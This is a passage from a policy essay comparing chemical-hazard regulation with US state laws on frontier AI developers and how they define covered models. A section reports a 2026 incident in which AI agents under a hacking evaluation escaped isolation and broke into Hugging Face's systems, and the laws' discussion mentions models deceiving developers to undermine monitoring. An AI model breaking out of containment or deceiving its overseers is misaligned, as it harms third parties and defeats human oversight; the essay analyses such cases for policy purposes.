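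Listing ammonium nitrate itself, without a retail exemption, would have been more likely to help. The company would then have had to consider how the fertiliser could explode in a building with wooden bins and no automatic sprinklers. The Board thinks the bins and the lack of sprinklers both plausibly contributed to the explosion.

Ammonium nitrate was on another federal list, which the Department of Homeland Security used to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists. Sites had to report to the department if they had 2,000 pounds of it in transportable packaging, or larger amounts in some other forms. The Board calculated that West had about 60 times the 2,000-pound threshold, but the company never reported, and the department did not know about its stock until the explosion. A list does little good if companies holding the chemicals do not know about it or ignore it. Congress let the legal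 authority for the programme expire in July 2023.

Farm suppliers opposed adding ammonium nitrate to OSHA's list. According to Feedstuffs, the Agricultural Retailers Association said that the Process Safety Management standard was meant for manufacturers and that OSHA could update a separate rule on storing ammonium nitrate. A storage rule may well suit a small shop better, since an instruction to keep fertiliser away from wood is easier to follow than a management system. The association's point about manufacturers is weaker, because the standard's definition of a process includes storage, and the explosion at West shows that a site can be deadly without manufacturing anything.

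In July 2015 OSHA tried to limit the exemption to businesses that government industry codes class as retail trade. By the fertiliser industry's count, this would have brought more than 3,800 sites under the standard because of their ammonia. Retailers sued, and in September 2016 a federal appeals court set the change aside because OSHA had not used the formal procedure for making a rule. On 13 August 2026, more than thirteen years after the explosion, the eCFR text still exempted retail facilities and did not list ammonium nitrate.

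A legislature that listed AI capabilities would probably hear requests to exempt universities, start-ups or non-profit developers, some of which could not afford to meet the full duties. Keeping them under the law with lighter duties would be safer, because a developer with a complete exemption would not have to find out what its model can do.

### Accidents with chemicals that were not on the list

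The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had warned about OSHA's list in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), eleven years before the explosion at West. Its investigators searched more than 40 databases and other sources for accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions, and found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of these killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor the EPA's rule covered.

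The fire association's ratings explain part of the gap. The association designed them to help emergency crews, and they describe how unstable a chemical is by itself or with water. But 36 percent of the incidents came from incompatible chemicals, and another 35 percent from runaway reactions, which speed up out of control. A chemical that is stable by itself can be dangerous when mixed with another. About 60 percent of the incidents involved chemicals that the association had not rated or had rated 0, meaning no special hazard. Only 10 percent involved chemicals rated 3 or 4.

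The source OSHA used covered only 325 chemicals, while more than 200,000 appear in national and international regulations. OSHA's final list had 137 chemicals, only 38 of which were listed because they were highly reactive.

The study shows which accidents the lists covered, but not how well the rules worked. Many of the incidents happened before OSHA issued its standard in 1992, so the standard could not have prevented them. The Board described its data as limited, and it found information about causes for only 20 percent of the incidents. The two lists are fairly short but include the chemicals in a large minority of the accidents, so they identified dangerous chemicals better than chance would. Still, incidents involving unlisted chemicals were too common to treat as exceptions.

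The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that lists of chemicals were inadequate for reactive hazards, no matter how regulators extended them. It voted 5–0 to ask OSHA to cover dangerous combinations of chemicals as well as individual ones. The Board suggested objective criteria, such as how much heat a reaction gives off, and wanted companies to consult several sources of information about what might react.

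Don Connelly, representing the chemical industry's American Chemistry Council, told a public meeting that voluntary guidance and better training were the best way to reduce these accidents, EHS Today reported. The Board's findings give some reason to doubt that guidance is enough. Publicly available literature described the hazards in more than 90 percent of the incidents, but the companies it surveyed did not generally use the books and software that could have warned them.

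AI models can also become dangerous in combination. A model that fails a test of hacking ability may pass when it can run code, search the web or hand parts of the job to another model. A law that lists capabilities should therefore specify the tools available in the test and require a new test when a developer adds tools. OSHA borrowed a scale made for another purpose, and lawmakers should be wary of doing the same. A benchmark that ranks models for customers who want programming help may be a poor guide to which models could help a criminal.

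### Seveso III: covering substances by hazard class

The European Union's main law on industrial accidents is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It uses another method to cover chemicals that nobody has thought to name, listing hazard classes such as explosives, flammable gases and the most acutely toxic substances. The list also has 48 named entries, including chlorine and anhydrous ammonia.

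Most entries have two threshold quantities. At the lower one, the operator must tell the authorities what it has and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At the higher one, it must also produce a safety report, and emergency plans must be in place. For the most acutely toxic class, the thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes. These thresholds apply even to a new poison that regulators have never heard of, because EU rules based on a United Nations system determine the poison's class, and the class determines the threshold.

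Seveso III also covers some substances that the classification system leaves out, such as waste. If an unclassified substance could cause a similar major accident under the conditions at the site, the operator must provisionally treat it as belonging to the closest category. A substance may also have a dangerous property but be unable to cause a major accident. In the directive's preamble, the European Union asks the Commission to look for such substances and propose laws to exclude them from the directive.

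Broad coverage does not guarantee strict coverage. For several named substances, OSHA's rule applies at much smaller quantities than Seveso III does:

| Substance | OSHA threshold | Lower Seveso III threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.05 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 0.7 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 4.5 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate | Not listed | 1,250 tonnes |

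Even Seveso III would probably not have covered West. The company had at most 145 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, including the railcar's load, and about 15 tonnes of ammonia. The directive would have applied if the fertiliser had failed the EU's detonation test, because the threshold then falls to 10 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate normally belongs to the class of oxidising solids, which make other materials burn more fiercely, and that class has a threshold of 50 tonnes. But the quantities in a substance's own entry override those for its class, so listing ammonium nitrate by name made the rule more lenient.

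There is little evidence on how many accidents the European approach has prevented. According to the directive's preamble, the previous version made accidents less likely and less harmful, but the rate of major accidents stayed stable.

Operators must also add up different substances with similar hazards. They divide the quantity of each by its threshold, and the directive applies if the fractions add up to at least 1. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia is below both lower thresholds, but

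6 ÷ 10 + 25 ÷ 50 = 1.1,

so the directive covers it. This prevents a company from storing many toxic chemicals in amounts just below their separate limits.

AI capabilities may not add up in this way. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an unskilled attacker has a 10 percent chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90 percent increases this to 9 in 1,000, while a model that raises the chance at every stage to 50 percent increases it to 125 in 1,000. A law that applied only to models with outstanding performance at any one stage would cover the first model but not the second, which is far more dangerous. Testing whole attacks avoids this mistake but costs more.

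Hazard classes also depend on agreed methods of measurement. A laboratory can classify an unfamiliar liquid by measuring the temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite. AI testers have no comparable system for capabilities that nobody has named, so a law covering "any capability as dangerous as those listed" would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them. Such a clause could still be useful for requiring developers to report a worrying capability and test it further, much as Seveso III gives unclassified substances a provisional classification.

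### Explosives precursors: substance, concentration and buyer

Who owns a chemical matters less in accident rules than in rules against deliberate misuse, because a leak does not depend on the owner's intentions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals that someone could use to make a bomb. Under the regulation, what is legal depends on the substance, its concentration and the status of the buyer.

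A precursor is "restricted" if it is on the regulation's list and its concentration is above the limit for that substance. Members of the public may not acquire, possess or use a restricted precursor. An EU country may offer them licences for some substances, but only up to a second, higher limit. A professional user is a person or organisation that can demonstrate a need for the substance for a trade, business or profession, and may buy it without such a licence.

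| Concentration | Member of the public | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Above the limit but not the upper limit | Only with a licence, where the country offers one | Allowed with a demonstrable need |
| Above the upper limit | Forbidden | Allowed with a demonstrable need |

According to guidelines from the European Commission (2020), the regulation also excludes uniform mixtures of more than five ingredients if each listed substance makes up less than 1 percent of the mixture's weight. Sellers therefore do not have to treat many complex everyday products as precursors.

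A ban on sales to the whole public is highly over-inclusive, since almost none of these people want to make a bomb. The European Union justifies it by arguing that the public has only a "negligible legitimate use" for the strongest concentrations, because weaker ones or other products would do the same job. A gardener who has to buy a different product loses much less than the women at Johnson Controls, who lost access to better-paid work. The EU's categories also depend on what buyers need the chemical for, which they can document, whereas the women were excluded because of their sex and could avoid this only by undergoing sterilisation.

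The regulation requires sellers to report any transaction that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. This duty covers professional customers too, because a rule based only on the buyer's status would miss a professional who planned an attack. It also covers some substances that the public may buy freely, so the authorities can learn of a suspicious purchase without banning the product for everyone.

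AI companies can similarly offer tiered access to models, giving vetted professionals more of a dangerous capability than the public. The argument for the chemical rule applies to AI models only if a weaker version meets most people's needs. Restricting a model's ability to write attack code may do the public little harm, but blocking all questions about software flaws would also hinder a small business trying to protect itself. Such rules suit chemicals better than software in one respect, because a professional who passes a drum of chemicals to a friend no longer has it, while someone who leaks a model's trained parameters can supply any number of people and keep the original.

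### The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion

Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. OSHA's standard and Seveso III cover a factory based on how much phosgene it has, regardless of what it makes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, whether phosgene is banned depends on its intended use.

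The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A laboratory that makes a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks may have a permitted purpose, but testing masks would not justify making several tonnes.

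The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories international inspectors may visit routinely, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. The strictest schedule contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, while the most lenient contains phosgene and other chemicals that industry uses in large amounts.

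Separating the prohibition from the schedules has worked well for chemicals that the schedules left out, even though inspection of them is weaker. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because water companies and factories use so much of it, but using it to kill people is still illegal. In 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Also in 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not yet on the schedules. Governments agreed to add these agents in 2019, but the attack was already illegal when it happened.

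An AI law could likewise prohibit anyone from developing or using a system to cause mass harm, and require testing for a narrower list of capabilities. The ban could then cover new methods of attack while officials update the testing list. Rules on DNA synthesis can similarly combine a list of dangerous sequences for screening with a broader ban on misuse.

The criterion would do less about careless developers. A company that trains a general model for office work has a legitimate purpose, so it does not violate a rule that depends on intent, even if its model can also plan an attack and may be as dangerous as one that criminals built. The requirement that types and quantities match the purpose may be more useful. A regulator could ask why a customer-service product needs detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious, and tell the developer to remove or block that knowledge if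 there is no good answer. But a developer of a general assistant can claim that almost any knowledge serves its purpose, so the question would mainly work for specialised products.

### Hazard alone, or hazard and exposure

A substance's purpose, its buyers and where they keep it all affect how likely it is to cause harm. Chemical regulators have long disagreed about how much these facts should count when they decide whether to allow a substance at all. EU pesticide law gives such facts little weight for some of the most dangerous ingredients. Under a 2009 regulation that began to apply in 2011, regulators check an active ingredient's intrinsic properties against "cut-off criteria". If the ingredient meets one, they generally refuse approval without calculating how much harm its use would do.

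Regulators reject any ingredient that is known or presumed to cause heritable mutations, whatever the exposure. They also reject one that is known or presumed to cause cancer or damage reproduction, unless people's exposure under realistic conditions is negligible, as in a closed system. They can temporarily approve certain other ingredients they would normally reject if crops face a serious danger that nothing else can control. Exposure therefore matters in limited cases, but a manufacturer cannot win approval by arguing that the expected number of cancers is small.

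Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, criticised regulation by hazard alone in *Risk versus Hazard* (2011). He argued that regulators can tell little about the harm a chemical will do from its harmful properties unless they also consider how much of it reaches people. A ban based on hazard can remove a useful product and lead people to use a substitute whose dangers are less well known. He also thought European regulators switched inconsistently between hazard and risk.

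Invented figures illustrate his objection. Suppose one pesticide causes cancer in 1 of every 1,000 people exposed to it, but only 200 trained workers use it. It will cause 0.2 cases on average. A second pesticide causes cancer in 1 of every 100,000 people exposed to it, but it reaches 2 million people through their food, so it will cause 20 cases on average. If only the first meets the cut-off criteria, the law bans the pesticide that does less harm.

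Defenders of the criteria reply that estimating exposure is slow and that the estimates are often too low. If 40,000 people come into contact with the first pesticide, it will cause 40 cases, not 0.2. The EPA spent ten years preparing the ban on most asbestos products that it issued in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly weighed milder measures.

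Exposure can also increase after an assessment. West Fertilizer put up its building in 1961, and the town later grew towards it. By the time of the 2013 explosion, a nursing home stood 500 feet from the site and a school 552 feet away. An estimate from the 1960s would have missed most of the people the explosion endangered.

These replies are strongest where nobody can control or reverse the exposure, while Löfstedt's objection is stronger where an operator can contain the substance and an outsider can check. The EPA's Risk Management Program reflects both arguments to some extent. A site comes under the rule if it has enough of a listed chemical, but its duties are much lighter if the worst possible release would not significantly affect the public and the site has had no accident with specified off-site consequences in the past five years. A slow exposure estimate therefore delays the company's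 move to lighter duties rather than its neighbours' protection.

The same distinction matters for AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block customers and withdraw the model if it has underestimated the risk. If it releases the model's weights openly, it cannot recall the copies or control who uses them, so an underestimate is much harder to correct. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to judge open-weight releases mainly by capability. They could allow lighter duties for an equally capable model on the developer's servers if someone other than the developer checks who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

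## State laws for large AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. None of them lists dangerous capabilities the way chemical regulators list substances. The compute threshold comes from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, adopted the same threshold, and the dispute over that bill explains much of what the later laws cover and leave out.

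### SB 1047 and the veto

An early version of SB 1047 dealt more directly with hazards than the laws that followed it. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined a model as having a "hazardous capability" if people could use the model to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. The harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But the definition applied only to a "covered model", so a hazardous capability was not what brought a developer under the bill.

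The version of the bill that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much computation (Bullock et al., *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, 2024). The second criterion was meant to keep the bill from going out of date as training became more efficient. However, it measured general performance, and a model can do well on general benchmarks without being useful to a criminal.

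Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a figure that helps to show how large 10^26 is. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 526,000 chip-weeks,

or about 10,000 of these chips running for a year.

Critics said California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly replaced its performance criterion for covered models with a minimum cost. The final version covered models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" if the cost "exceeds one hundred million dollars", as well as some expensive modifications of those models.

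The second test, the performance trigger, brought more models under the bill, but the cost floor excluded some. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without coming under the bill. Bullock and colleagues point out that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only a new law could have changed the cost floor.

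SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have banned releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million. The ban therefore depended on how dangerous a model was, but the bill would have covered only models with large enough training runs.

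Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

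These two complaints lead to different laws. A rule about capabilities would cover a small model that can design viruses, even if it were used only in a laboratory. A rule about high-risk settings would cover software that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first, which may have no dangerous capability. Newsom didn't choose between them but asked for a solution based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

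### One trigger in three states

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold he had criticised. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

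New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's phrase about computing power word for word and has the same revenue test, "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars".

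Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act again sets a threshold of "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and defines large developers as those with "annual gross revenues in excess of $500,000,000".

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,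 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages its own internal use of models. The duties therefore address dangerous capabilities, and each company sets its own thresholds for them.

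The states differ more in how they check compliance:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers whether the developer complies with the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework whose thresholds are too high.

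### Who is covered

McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's summary of the Illinois law, expects it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The position of less obvious companies is easier to see with some invented ones:

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Duties under the three laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology giant | 3 × 10^26 | $40 billion | All of them |
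| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 | $80 million | Short reports, incident reports and honesty about risk |
| Large firm with an efficient model | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | None |
| Laboratory with a virus-design model | 10^23 | $5 million | None |
| Company that only runs other developers' models | None | $10 billion | None |

A start-up's model may be as dangerous as a large developer's, but none of the three laws requires the start-up to test it. The California and New York laws impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers, so a start-up that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing those penalties. California does, however, protect certain employees who report a danger.

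SB 53 does not cover the virus-design laboratory, because the laboratory uses too little compute and its specialised model is probably not a foundation model anyway. Newsom's objection about small, specialised models therefore applies just as well to SB 53, which he signed. The main difference is that SB 53 requires companies to publish and report information, while SB 1047 would have banned some releases. Covering a harmless model is therefore less of a burden under SB 53, but failing to cover a dangerous one is just as serious.

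Biden's executive order, since revoked, had partly dealt with this gap. According to Bullock and colleagues, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The amount of computation was still a proxy for biological danger.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. It held off to avoid burdening smaller companies, according to another finding in the law. During drafting, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For the safety and reporting duties, that definition covers only frontier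 models, so a small model that helped someone kill thousands of people would not count as a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which covers any foundation model that a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys.

Companies that build on other developers' models are mostly outside these laws too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on another developer's model. A company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training is probably not a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. New York's original law covered distilled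 models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, but the 2026 amendments dropped them.

### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based regulation in July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53. Most of their argument is about the flaws in compute thresholds, but they also think that rules about uses burden too many businesses and that it is too early to rely on capabilities as a trigger.

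The first problem is that training compute no longer corresponds closely to capability. No research had shown that models above 10^26 operations were particularly likely to cause a catastrophe, and most supporters of SB 1047 saw the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

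The o1 models also perform better when they have more time to think. A model's capability can therefore vary with how much computing power its operator gives it, which a threshold for training compute doesn't capture. Such a threshold would also assess a hundred small models separately even if they worked together. This evidence is about mathematics and coding, and only coding has an obvious connection to a dangerous capability. It shows that compute can be an inaccurate measure of a model's ability, but not that a model capable of causing a catastrophe has already fallen below the threshold.

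The second problem is deciding which computing power to count. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, and the total could include or exclude the computing power used to generate it. The same is true of computing power used in training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. Future models may also keep learning after release, in which case training never ends. The three state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but they do not explicitly address generated data or failed runs.

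These choices can decide whether a law applies. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually used only about 1 percent as much compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run, and this is 85 percent of the total, then the total is

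(9 × 10^25) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 × 10^26.

The state laws would cover this model, but a rule that counted only the main training run would not. The states' shared wording avoids some confusion, though their agencies and courts could still interpret it differently.

The third part of the argument is that some risks would not appear in any description of a model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, which a foreign government could steal and use to build its own powerful models. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such mistakes. Two of its models might be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The danger would come from the combination, as it did in the chemical accidents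 caused by incompatible substances.

Some proponents of regulating AI developers as companies compare them to banks. US regulators approve medicines one at a time because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory will not usually make that pill riskier. They supervise banks largely as institutions because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison fits a model that runs on its developer's own servers better than an open-weight model, whose copies the developer no longer controls.

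Their sample trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research would cover somewhat different companies than the states' revenue test. A start-up that spends $2 billion on research and earns almost nothing would be covered, but it would have only the lighter duties under the state laws. A supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model for $150 million would be a large frontier developer under the state laws, because its grocery sales count as revenue, but would fall below the research threshold. The trigger also counts planned spending for the current year, so it can apply to a fast-growing company before it has had a year of high revenue.

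A spending trigger also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. Under the state laws, a developer must decide when it has modified a model "substantially" enough to publish another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead let regulators require covered companies to regularly disclose any major new capabilities they have found in anything they are training, storing or deploying. They estimate that only five to ten US firms work at the frontier, and they expect this group to change more slowly than the technology.

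A developer could try to evade such a law by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to handle this. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes look past the legal separation between a company and its owners. With so few firms involved, a sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice. The states use a similar safeguard, adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. These measures work better against subsidiaries than against mislabelled spending. A company near the limit might describe some research as ordinary product development, and an official would have to examine the work itself to tell the difference.

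Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise they call potentially sensible as an intermediate step, in which a model's training compute triggers duties that cover the whole company. SB 53 is close to this. A single training run makes a company a frontier developer, and the framework that large developers must publish covers internal governance and security as well as models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

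An incident in July 2026 offers a test of the argument about company conduct. OpenAI was evaluating how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

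This incident supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The harm came from a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have taken effect too late. Much depended on how well OpenAI had isolated the agents and how quickly it noticed what they were doing, neither of which is a property of a model.

But the models' capabilities also mattered, since agents that couldn't hack would not have broken in, however poor the isolation. The incident is a good reason to regulate how companies conduct tests, but a weaker reason to regulate only large companies, because a small developer could make the same mistake with an equally capable model. A hazard-targeted rule could require anyone who tests a model for hacking ability to contain it properly. Any law that makes more developers run dangerous tests needs this requirement, or it may cause some of the accidents it is meant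 to prevent.

SB 53 was in force at the time, and its trigger describes a company like OpenAI. Whether such a break-in must be reported to the state is less clear. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
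- A frontier model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injured nobody and did much less than $1 billion in damage would not fit the first three kinds of incident. The fourth might apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so lawyers could argue about what the test was for. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A law that covers the right company can therefore still miss a serious warning if its duties are too narrow.

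### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may miss too much. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, companies well behind the frontier could build models that help people make biological weapons. They think regulating the leading companies, whose models would pose new dangers first, would still be necessary, but they admit they have no very good answer for the others. They consider strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry that such rules could threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

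Open-weight models make this objection more urgent. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to figures its Chinese competitor Xiaomi cited in September 2026. Earlier that month GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 53. The index doesn't measure help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a nine-point gap can't be converted directly into months of lag. Still, companies other than the leading ones clearly have highly capable models too.

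Whether the state laws cover Moonshot depends on its revenue and how much compute it used, and a US state would have difficulty enforcing a fine against a company in China. A rule targeting dangerous capabilities would be difficult to enforce there for the same reason, but it could apply to US firms that offer the public a dangerous open-weight model trained by another company. If the rule covered whoever holds the capability, it could require a firm running such a model on its own servers to add safeguards. The state laws don't cover that firm because it did not train the model.

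Slow legislation adds to the problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January each year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Suppose a leading company's model gains a dangerous capability in February 2027 and an open-weight model has it a year later. The department recommends a change in January 2028, the legislature passes it that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2029. By then, people would have had the open-weight model for eleven months, and the new law could not recall their copies.

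### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a crude proxy, but they defend it as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues did. Compute is easy to calculate, and the company that supplies it can check the amount without learning the developer's secrets. With a given method, less compute generally produces a less capable model, so a developer that stays under the limit usually gives up some capability.

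A developer above the compute threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate its model, and the results would determine which safeguards were necessary. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, as long as they could remove them if the model turned out to be harmless. Used this way, a compute threshold can cover some harmless models as long as it doesn't miss many dangerous ones.

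This answers much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism about over-inclusion, but less of their point about o1-mini, because a compute filter misses dangerous models that fall below its threshold. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. The sudden success of small reasoning models suggests it can also change quickly.

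The state laws follow only half of this advice, because they filter developers first by compute but then by revenue, rather than by the capability evaluation Heim and Koessler recommend. The start-up with $80 million in revenue meets the compute threshold, but its revenue is too low for the laws to require any evaluation. If the states required every frontier developer to run a basic set of tests, and based the heavier duties on the results, they would cover such a company without imposing the full framework on it.

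In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado goes further and proposes basing the definition itself on capabilities. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025, and she cites projections from the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also make smaller models that inherit much of a larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. She wants Congress to have a federal AI standards centre write a definition based on the relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly.

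Her figures are stronger evidence that small models are missed than that harmless ones are burdened. The 200 models may belong to far fewer companies, and those with less than $500 million in revenue would have to file only the short reports and incident reports. A capability-based definition would also need a rule for deciding who has to test, and Heim and Koessler would use compute for that.

Maldonado wants the definition to identify both the models at today's technological frontier and those that pose the greatest risks, but these can be different models. The frontier advances every year, while a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, even if dozens of others have surpassed it. SB 53 has the same ambiguity, because it tells the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that cover models "at the frontier". If the department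 follows this closely, it will tend to raise the compute threshold as the leading models grow, although Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower it. A threshold meant to prevent a particular harm should rise only if that harm becomes less likely or less severe, for example because potential victims have better defences.

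## The EU AI Act and rules by type of use

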